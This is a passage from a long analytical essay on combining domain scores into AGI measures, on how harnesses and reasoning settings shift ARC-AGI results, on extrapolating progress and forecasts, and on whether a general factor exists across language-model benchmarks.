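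Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. But their total is an arithmetic mean, so having no memory storage lowers it by only 10 points.

Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. The proposed score is the average height of the curve of M_p as p runs from −1 to 1:

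AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The area under the curve (AUC) covers the range of means from the harmonic to the arithmetic. Fourati considers the minimum too strict to be practical because it changes only when the weakest score does. He prefers the AUC because it reflects both breadth and balance.

If any score is zero, the geometric mean is 0, and the formula for negative p requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶ and describes this value as the smallest detectable level of competence.

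At p = 1, Fourati gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 58%. The GPT-5 score is one percentage point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. At p = 0.5 the two models score 16% and 50%, and at p = 0 they score 0% and 16%. Both score 0% at p = −0.5 and p = −1. The AUC is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

The domain scores as Hendrycks and colleagues now publish them, with the zeros left in, give slightly different figures:

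| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise in points | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 57% | 30 | 2.1 |
| p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 34 | 3.2 |
| p = 0.25 | 5% | 39% | 33 | 7.2 |
| p = 0 or below | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

For GPT-5 at p = 0.5, the square roots of the ten scores add up to about 70.05. Their average is 7.005, and squaring that gives 49%.

A stricter rule lowers both scores, but GPT-4's falls faster, so the improvement looks larger as a ratio, rising from 2.1 at p = 1 to 3.2 at p = 0.5. When p is above 0, the total equals the generalized mean of the non-zero scores multiplied by (share of non-zero scores)^(1/p). GPT-4 has non-zero scores in six domains and GPT-5 in nine, so their multipliers are 0.6 and 0.9 at p = 1, and 0.36 and 0.81 at p = 0.5. GPT-5's mean across its non-zero scores is about 1.4 times GPT-4's at both values of p. Almost all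 of the change in the ratio therefore comes from the number of zeros.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 1, both in points and as a ratio, and Fourati's AUC also improves more than threefold. The lead diminishes sharply under stricter rules, as Fourati writes, but only once p gets close to 0. The same scores can support both the claim that GPT-5 is much further from general intelligence than its 57% suggests and the claim that progress since GPT-4 has been faster than the published totals suggest.

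The replacement for zero has a large effect too. The geometric means with three different replacements are:

| Each zero becomes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.2% | 15% | 66 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 24% | 17 |
| 1% | 9% | 39% | 4.2 |

Fourati's 16% for GPT-5 corresponds to the first row, where 10⁻⁶ is a fraction of full marks. Nobody could design a memory test that distinguished 0.0001% from 0.01%, yet choosing one over the other changes GPT-5's score by 9 points.

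A system that narrowly misses every pass mark scores zero, so a zero here doesn't mean a complete lack of ability. If a grader gave GPT-5 one of the 10 points for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%. A rule this sensitive to low scores needs the kind of natural zero that UNDP looked for.

Averaging over many values of p avoids picking one, but the result still depends on the range chosen. For a system that scores zero in one domain, the half of the curve below p = 0 adds almost nothing to the area, so averaging only from 0 to 1 would nearly double both AUC scores. A system with full marks in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but an AUC below 40% over the full range.

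Fourati also compares the AUC with scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles. These scores are closer to the model's AUC of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's AUC of 7% is close to its score of 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. These comparisons are weak support for the AUC, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and an easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

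### What each rule assumes

The right rule depends partly on how many processes a typical task needs. Suppose each score is a system's chance of success at one process. If every task used exactly one process, and all processes came up equally often, the arithmetic mean would be the share of tasks the system completed. If every task used all ten, and success at each were independent of the others, the chance of completing a task would be the product of the ten scores. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product, so it would rank systems by their chance of completing a task.

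The harmonic mean gives the overall speed if the scores are working speeds at successive stages of a job and every stage involves the same amount of work. If the stages run at the same time, as on an assembly line, the slowest stage determines the overall speed, so the minimum is the right choice.

Real tasks differ in which abilities they require. Someone can translate a letter without remembering previous letters, but managing a six-month project requires remembering earlier work. Fourati's evidence that human abilities depend on one another is a good reason to doubt that scores should simply be added, but it doesn't show that every ability limits every task. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks. Until researchers know this, no value of p has strong empirical support.

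The strictest rules also give the wrong result for some people. A blind mathematician would score zero on visual processing, and so would have a geometric mean of 0% across the ten domains. Someone with severe amnesia who could still reason and hold a conversation would also get 0%. Both have serious limitations in some situations, but a measure of general intelligence that scores them at zero is plainly wrong. Values of p between 0 and 1 are easier to defend, because they penalise an uneven profile without letting a zero in one domain reduce the overall score to zero.

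### When one ability stands in for another

A formula may let any strength offset any weakness, but in real systems only certain strengths make up for certain weaknesses. Copying text quickly does not make up for being unable to remember it. A long context window can partly replace lasting memory, however, because a user can paste in last week's conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions." For example, developers use long contexts to make up for a lack of memory storage, and external search to make up for unreliable recall of what a model already knows. Search also hides the lack of a memory for private conversations and changing circumstances. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

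Reynolds proposes a test for whether an aid improves a real ability or covers up a missing one, which is called a contortion. The tester runs the system with all its aids, then with damaged ones, and finally with none. Damaging the aids might mean corrupting 30% of the entries in a search database or cutting the context window to 20% of its length. In an invented example, one system's score falls from 80% to 45% and then to 20%, while another's falls from 80% to 70% and then to 65%. Reynolds would conclude that the aids cover up a missing ability in the first system and improve a real one in the second. Under the suggested limits, a loss of less than 20 points at each step indicates a real ability, while a loss of more than 30 points at the first step, or a near-total collapse at the second, indicates a contortion.

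The test measures how much a system depends on an aid, which matters if the aid might fail. It doesn't show whether the ability is real. A very short-sighted person can read almost nothing without glasses but reads perfectly well with them. If a search tool is built into a system and always available, removing it means testing a system that nobody uses, which is partly why Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems.

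It is more useful to test whether a substitute works across the full range of what the missing process would do. If a system relies on a long context window instead of lasting memory, the tester can increase the demand from remembering ten facts for an hour to remembering thousands for several months, with some facts changing along the way. If the system still answers correctly at a reasonable cost, the context window is an adequate substitute for lasting memory. If it succeeds for a day but fails after a month, the context window is a real capability for short jobs, but it hides the lack of lasting memory that longer jobs need.

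An index can allow for real substitutions by combining scores in two stages. The HDI takes the ordinary average of two measures of schooling, then the geometric mean of education, health and income. A similar rule for AI might average working memory with memory storage, on the assumption that a long context can partly replace storage, and then take the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores. GPT-5 would get 20% for the combined memory score, and its total would be 54% instead of 0%. GPT-4 would stay at 0% because it still has zeros for reasoning, vision and hearing. GPT-5's entire total would depend on the assumption about memory, so that assumption would need good evidence from tests with increasing demands.

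### Publishing the profile instead

Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total score, so they don't need weights or rules for combining scores across faculties. They propose publishing only a percentile for each of the ten faculties, and they describe three example profiles.

- A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations.
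- A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

Well under half of people score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would, but the real share is larger because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others (the positive manifold). A system that scored above the median on all ten would therefore be more consistently capable than the typical person.

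Some systems can be compared without a total score. GPT-5 ranks at least as high as GPT-4 under every choice of weights and every rule in the family. When two systems are each better at different processes, the profile shows where they differ, and readers have to decide which differences matter to them.

A profile still involves combining scores, because each faculty covers several tests. Burnell and colleagues suggest either aggregating the test results or fitting a statistical model like those used in educational testing. In Fourati's calculations, GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing falls to 33% if its five parts count equally, and to almost nothing with a geometric mean. A single score in the profile can also hide large changes on individual questions. Reynolds describes an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons between scores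 with and without it. The average score changed by a median of only 0.7 percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The average size of the change on individual questions had a median of 6.8 points.

Someone making a practical decision can set a minimum score for each process that matters and allow trade-offs only above those minimums. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that refuses any memo citing a case that can't be found, however good the rest is. The same firm might reasonably trade a little speed for better writing. If it used an arithmetic mean for both choices, fast work could make up for citing a case that can't be found.

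Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile alongside their total. This seems best, because people who follow progress will want one number and will probably average the profile themselves if nobody provides one.

### Checking the total

Anyone who publishes a total can also show how much it depends on the weights. Reynolds recommends reporting the total with equal weights, along with the range of totals that other defensible weights produce. For example, each of the ten domains might be allowed to count for 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%. GPT-5's total is then highest when its five best domains get 15% each and the other five get 5% each, and lowest when those weights are reversed.

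| | Lowest | Equal weights | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.5% | 27% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.5% | 57% | 70.5% |
| Rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in points | 18 | 30 | 42 |

The lowest and highest rises use the same weights for both models. Between the two extremes, the size of GPT-5's lead more than doubles.

The combination rule needs the same check, because it can reverse the order of two systems. Fourati also applies the AUC to 17 benchmark scores for four models from 2025. On those benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 57%. Their geometric means are 40% and 42%, which puts Claude ahead. The order changes mainly because of a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads under both rules.

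## Reading change over time

In the formula I(t) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(t), only the scores xᵢ(t) change over time. If anything else changes, the difference between two totals reflects both AI progress and changes in the measurement. A fair comparison therefore requires the same weights, process set, tests, scoring, human baseline, permitted tools, and harness (the software that connects a model to a test).

### How the conditions slip

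The set of processes a measure covers can change while its name stays the same. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from examples. It scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver also has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. A chart of "the ARC-AGI score" that switched from one version to the other would show a steep drop even though the model was the same.

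Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately specify tasks instead of a fixed dataset, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. Their definition therefore remains usable after a test becomes saturated or leaks into training data, but scores from 2025 and 2027 may come from different questions. A tester can relate the scores by giving both tests to the same system. If GPT-5 scored 50% on an old memory test and 35% on its replacement, a later system's 35% on the replacement would show no progress over GPT-5. The tester has to run the new test on the older model before the developer withdraws that model.

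Scoring can also be inconsistent. GPT-5's total is now 57%, but in October 2025 a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, listed it as 58%.

ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level of each game is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, so people who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. By that estimate, a system that scores 50% is slightly ahead of the average tester.

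ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

### One model, two scores

The ARC-AGI series is designed mainly to test one process, inferring unfamiliar rules, and scores on it have risen very quickly. ARC-AGI-2 went from very hard to nearly saturated in little more than a year. The two versions of GPT-5 that Fourati cites scored 10% and 18% on it in 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 85% in April 2026. In late October 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was a best score of 96.5% before 2027.

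ARC-AGI-3 moved even faster. OpenAI's models went from GPT-5.5's 0.4% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%, which came from a different harness. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
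|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% (about $26,000) | 98.6% (about $17,000) |
| High | 54.8% (about $41,000) | 99.9% (about $19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% (about $38,000) | 98.0% (about $21,000) |
| None | 35.2% (about $50,000) | 96.7% (about $23,000) |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to select what to write in its notes and carry forward. The 62.7% therefore measures Astra's performance under conditions that other models also face. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. The 99.9% measures Astra together with those features, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

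OpenAI's experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol show why such features matter. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

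Astra's extra 37 points come mostly from better support for keeping track of what it has already worked out. They can't come from a better ability to infer rules, because the games and the model were the same in both harnesses. A test aimed at one process can therefore give a low score because of a weakness in another, in this case memory.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 92 points. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, points out that these figures come from different harnesses and that TNW had made the same comparison itself. In the Standard harness, the rise is 55 points, which is the figure to use for progress between the two models and still a huge gain for one generation.

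Software developers can also build their own harnesses. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests because the vendor is reporting on its own product.

### The line from 27% to 57%

A simple forecast is to extend a straight line through the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months from March 2023 to August 2025, or about 12.5 points a year. At that pace, GPT-5's remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, and the total would reach 100% in January 2029.

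Applying the same method to each domain gives a very different result:

| Domain | Points gained | Points missing | Full marks at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Already reached |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Already reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | January 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
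| Working memory | 2 | 6 | November 2032 |
| Memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |
| Memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Total | 30 | 43 | |

Reading and writing and mathematics supplied 10 of the 30 points gained, and both are now at their maximum scores. Memory retrieval, speed and memory storage account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and their scores didn't change. If every domain continued at its own pace until it reached its maximum, the total would be about 74% in January 2029 and would never pass 77%. The total would follow the line to 100% only if domains with no recorded progress started to improve just as others reached their maximum, and fast enough to keep the total rising at 12.5 points a year.

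Some of the gains also can't be repeated. The version of GPT-4 tested could not take in images or sound, so it scored zero for visual and auditory processing. GPT-5 earned 10 points across the two. Adding hearing to a system that had none can raise its score suddenly, but improving that hearing afterwards is a different type of work.

The domain-by-domain forecast could also be too pessimistic, because pass marks hide some progress. GPT-5 still gets no points for visual reasoning. Yet Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. People averaged 88.9%.

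The flat score for memory retrieval depends partly on which systems the testers chose. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lose points for inventing facts, but Khoja and Hiscott found that Anthropic's Claude models invented them much less often, at close to the human rate. Testing the best system available at each date, instead of only OpenAI models, might therefore have shown progress.

Small differences in grading also matter. If graders had given GPT-4 three points more and GPT-5 three points fewer, the line would reach 100% in spring 2030, while the opposite errors would move that date to April 2028. Two scores also can't show whether progress is speeding up, since a straight line fits any two points. Epoch AI can check for acceleration with its capabilities index because the index covers many models and dates.

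### Forecasts from the scores

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because systems still had to overcome barriers such as hallucination and the inability to keep learning. They did not extrapolate from past scores. The year has passed, but nobody has tested the forecast properly. In August 2026, the group's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

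Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, made a more specific forecast in his essay with Hiscott. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The straight line reaches 95% in about September 2028, close to the date he gave a 50% chance, but his reasons are different. He and Hiscott judge how large an advance each gap requires. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

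To pass 95%, a system with full marks in the other nine domains would still need more than half the points for memory storage. Khoja's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether someone finds a way for models to keep learning after training. He and Hiscott also consider this gap the hardest to predict. In a later note, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the same dates.

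Traders on Manifold were more doubtful. Their prices implied these chances of a public release with a score above 95%:

| Released before the start of | 30 October 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |

Khoja's estimate of 50% by the end of 2028 is higher than the 30% implied by December prices in the market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*. The market apparently had only 11 traders, so its prices are weak evidence. Its rules also lower the chances slightly, because a model counts only if someone announces a credible score within six months of its release. Few systems have official scores, so there is a real possibility that a capable enough model would not count.

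Larger groups of forecasters have changed their minds quickly. Between July and 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system moved from August 2028 to September 2027, and the median for the first general system moved from October 2032 to November 2030. These questions use their own definitions of general AI, so the dates can't confirm or contradict a forecast about the ten domains. Shifts of about one and two years in three months do show that the estimates are provisional.

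Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. It has since said that this forecast failed. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize also said at launch that saturating the test would not prove a system was AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

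### Hanson's survey of researchers

Before there were scores to extrapolate, the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), tried asking researchers directly. Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. He asked people with about twenty years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. Most of the answers he collected up to 2017 were 10% or less:

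- Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning.
- Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation.
- Claire Cardie estimated 20% for natural language processing.
- Aaron Dollar estimated less than 1% for robotic grasping.
- Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint satisfaction problems had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

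T / f − T

At a rate of 5% in twenty years, the remaining time is 20 / 0.05 − 20 = 380 years, and at 10% it is 180 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

He asked about each field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that people couldn't look back and define the field by whatever had gone well. Fixing a set of processes before seeing the results serves the same purpose. However, his approach misses important subfields that didn't exist twenty years earlier.

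AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's calculation to a larger survey of machine learning researchers from 2016. The median time to human level, measured from 2020, was 372 years for Hanson's group of about 15 experts and 36 years for the 2016 survey. Experience accounted for part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, the median was 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their subfield and 142 years for those with at least twenty, of whom there were only eight.

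These answers could differ so much even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in fifteen years and another 15% in the next five. Someone who worked in it for all twenty years has seen an average of 1 percentage point a year and would expect the remaining 80 points to take 80 years. Someone who arrived for the last five has seen 3 points a year and would expect them to take 27. AI Impacts suggests this as one explanation, since 67% of the 2016 respondents thought that progress in their subfield was accelerating. Alternatively, newcomers may overestimate recent advances.

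The extrapolation also needs a rule for when a collection of subfields amounts to human-level AI. AI Impacts assumed that this happens when the median subfield reaches human level, but a general system might need nearly all of them to do so. AI Impacts also left out answers saying that a subfield had already reached human level, which makes the remaining distance look longer. The researchers were judging by impression, without agreed tests for how far a subfield had come or what counted as human level.

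Cardie's 2013 figure of 20% for language implies another 80 years of work, until 2093. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in 2025. The two standards aren't identical, but the forecast looks wrong by decades. The assumption of a constant rate failed badly for language, but it could still hold for robotic grasping. Hanson told The Blaze that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150, because impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and people are bad at judging how much is left to do.

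### Stating a trend honestly

A statement about progress should name everything that could have changed. For example, OpenAI's best ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra between July and September 2026. "AI went from 8% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3" is misleading because it leaves out these details. Scores should also be reported with the reasoning effort and cost of each run, because Astra's score in the Standard harness ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort.

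When a test or harness has to change, testers should run at least one system under both the old and new conditions and publish both results. Without that overlap, they should end the old series and start a new one. ARC Prize now labels each score on its leaderboard with the harness that produced it.

Anyone reporting a rise in the total score should also report the gain in each process and how far each process remains below its maximum score. For the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, this means adding that a third of it came from two domains now at their maximum, and that scores in three others did not change. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down need scores from at least three dates, and preferably many more.

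Anyone who extends the trend should forecast each process separately, stop each line at its maximum, and say what would have to happen in the processes that have not changed. The forecast should be a range that allows for grading errors. It should also specify who will score the later system, on which version of the tests, and by what date, so that people can check it.

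## What a partial measure says about general intelligence

Suppose a tester knows GPT-5's scores for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but not for the other seven domains. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points available in the first three domains, or 97%. The tester can work out its highest and lowest possible full score without knowing how one ability relates to another.

### Limits from arithmetic alone

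Let s be the share of the full weight that the tested processes carry, and x the system's score on them, from 0 to 1. The lowest possible total is s·x, which assumes that the system would fail everything else. The highest assumes full marks on everything else, which adds the remaining weight, 1 − s:

s·x ≤ full score ≤ s·x + 1 − s

For GPT-5, s is 0.3 and x is 0.97, so its full score lies between 29% and 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues published a total of 57%, but the three scores alone are consistent with any total in that range. The width of the range is always 1 − s, so a better result on the tested processes moves the range up without narrowing it. To narrow it to 10 points, a tester has to cover 90% of the weight.

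The same problem affects comparisons between systems. If the tests cover a share s of the total weight, we can be certain that one system has a higher total than another only if its lead on the tested processes exceeds (1 − s)/s. At 80% coverage, the lead must exceed 25 percentage points. If the tests cover half the weight or less, no lead is large enough to make the comparison certain.

A partial measure also leaves changes over time uncertain. On the three domains, GPT-5 gained 11 points of the full total over GPT-4. Depending on what happened in the other seven, the full total could have fallen by as much as 59 points or risen by as much as 81. If none of the seven got worse, it rose by at least 11 points. The published scores show a rise of 30 points.

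These limits apply to a weighted average. With a geometric mean, the lower limit would be 0% no matter how well the system did on the tests.

The calculation also treats the ten domains as the whole of intelligence. If they account for only 80% of the weight in a complete list, GPT-5's published score of 57% becomes a range of 46% to 66%, and the range based on the three domains alone becomes 23% to 99%. Estimating s reliably would require a complete list of processes and agreed weights for them.

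### Why a few tests are enough for people

Psychologists draw much narrower conclusions from a handful of tests because people's scores share a common factor, g. Suppose that each test has a correlation of L with g, which psychologists call its loading. With all scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a person's score on one test is

score = L × g + √(1 − L²) × e

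where e stands for everything specific to that test, including luck. When a psychologist adds up k such tests, the g parts all push the total in the same direction, while the specific parts partly cancel out. The correlation between the total and g is therefore

r = √(kL² / (1 + (k − 1)L²))

Any two of these tests, each with a loading of L on g, correlate at L². A loading of 0.7 gives 0.49, which is typical of human ability tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50. With that loading, a single test correlates with g at 0.70, the combined score on three tests at √(1.47 / 1.98), or about 0.86, and the combined score on ten at √(4.9 / 5.41), or about 0.95. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first few tests.

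The three-test total would also be a useful predictor of the total for all ten, with a correlation of about 0.91. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on the three tests has a 95% chance of scoring between 1.0 and 2.6 standard deviations above average on the ten, or from about the 84th percentile to above the 99th.

Predicting one particular untested ability is much harder. The three-test total correlates with it at only 0.7 × 0.86, or 0.60, and even a perfect measure of g would correlate with it at only 0.70. Knowing the three scores reduces the typical prediction error by about 20%. A common factor therefore predicts averages well, but a person with high general ability can still have a poor memory for faces.

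The formula assumes that the tests have nothing in common except g. Knowledge, reading and mathematics all depend on schooling as well as g, so tests of these three would reveal less about g than three more varied tests.

### Common factors in AI systems

Whether this shortcut works for machines depends on whether their scores share a factor too, and researchers have looked for one in several collections of language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used published results from HELM, a broad set of language tasks. Ilić and Gignac took their models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions.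 Krakauer chose major releases from the best-known developers. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis before testing some of the abilities that psychologists test in patients.

| Source | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors that together explain 82% of the variation |
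| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor that explains 66%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | One component that explains nearly 80%, or 97% with two more |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component that explains 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One general factor |

Most of these analyses found one dominant factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, although its comparison with random data would justify keeping up to three. Similarly, the capability number that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025 accounts for 81% of the variation on well-covered benchmarks. In people, g typically explains about half of the variation.

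The average loading in Ilić and Gignac's data is 0.81. At that loading, the formula predicts that three benchmarks would correlate at about 0.92 with the general factor, which is higher than three tests do for people. But Ilić and Gignac warn that their tests may exaggerate the factor. Many contain hundreds of questions, which removes much of the random error that weakens correlations between human tests. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.63. The 12 tests also leave out spatial ability, so they are more alike than the tests in a full human battery.

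Model size is one possible explanation for a common factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), model size explains about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor, so most of the variation must come from something else. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

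The 2023 analysis is the main exception. Burnell and colleagues interpreted their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next piece of text). The factors overlap, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a difference that a total score would hide. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common measure of fit for which Ilić and Gignac look for at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, produced a similar set of factors.

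### The factor belongs to the population

The strength of a common factor depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose five systems score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on one test, and each gets the same score on another. The correlation between the tests is 1. A developer then releases five copies of a specialised system that scores 90 on the first test and 10 on the second. Across all ten systems the correlation is −0.28, even though the original five are as general as before.

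Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, make this point about AI, where copying an unusual system is easy. Conversely, someone who analyses only large language models should expect their scores to rise and fall together, because the models have similar designs and overlapping training data. The resulting factor may not apply to a system with a different design.

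Krakauer's results depend heavily on when the models were released. When he removes the steady improvement of models over time, the share of the variation that the general factor explains falls from 90% to 77%. The factor explains 92% of the variation among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Among four later models, compared on a smaller set of four benchmarks, it explains only 64%. Krakauer concludes that AI systems are becoming more specialised as developers add reasoning and tools. That is plausible, but four models measured on four benchmarks are too few for a statistical test, and a couple of unusual models could have caused much of the fall from 92% to 77%.

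Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations are negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between abilities. The subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero, so the correlations between tests will average about −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53), which suggests that there are two narrower groups of abilities in addition to the general factor.

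### Rank is not level

A correlation shows how similarly two sets of scores rank systems, but not how high the scores are. If four systems score 40, 60, 80 and 100 on mathematics and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on long-term memory, the correlation is 1. The best system at mathematics is also the best at remembering, but it still remembers almost nothing.

If every system scores zero on a process, the correlation can't be calculated because the scores don't vary. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both score zero on memory storage. A sample of such systems could have a very strong general factor, but we couldn't use it to predict when a system would start to remember.

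A strong factor and a serious weakness can occur together. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models a test of spatial working memory, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them, only to work out what the record implied. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record and 0.98 with one. When the models worked from pictures, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same boxes.

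They also used two versions of Raven's matrices. People averaged 81% on the version with pictures, but a group of nine averaged about 44% on the version with letters and symbols. The models tended to score higher on the version with letters and symbols. Anyone who used the human results to predict which version would be harder for a machine would have been wrong.

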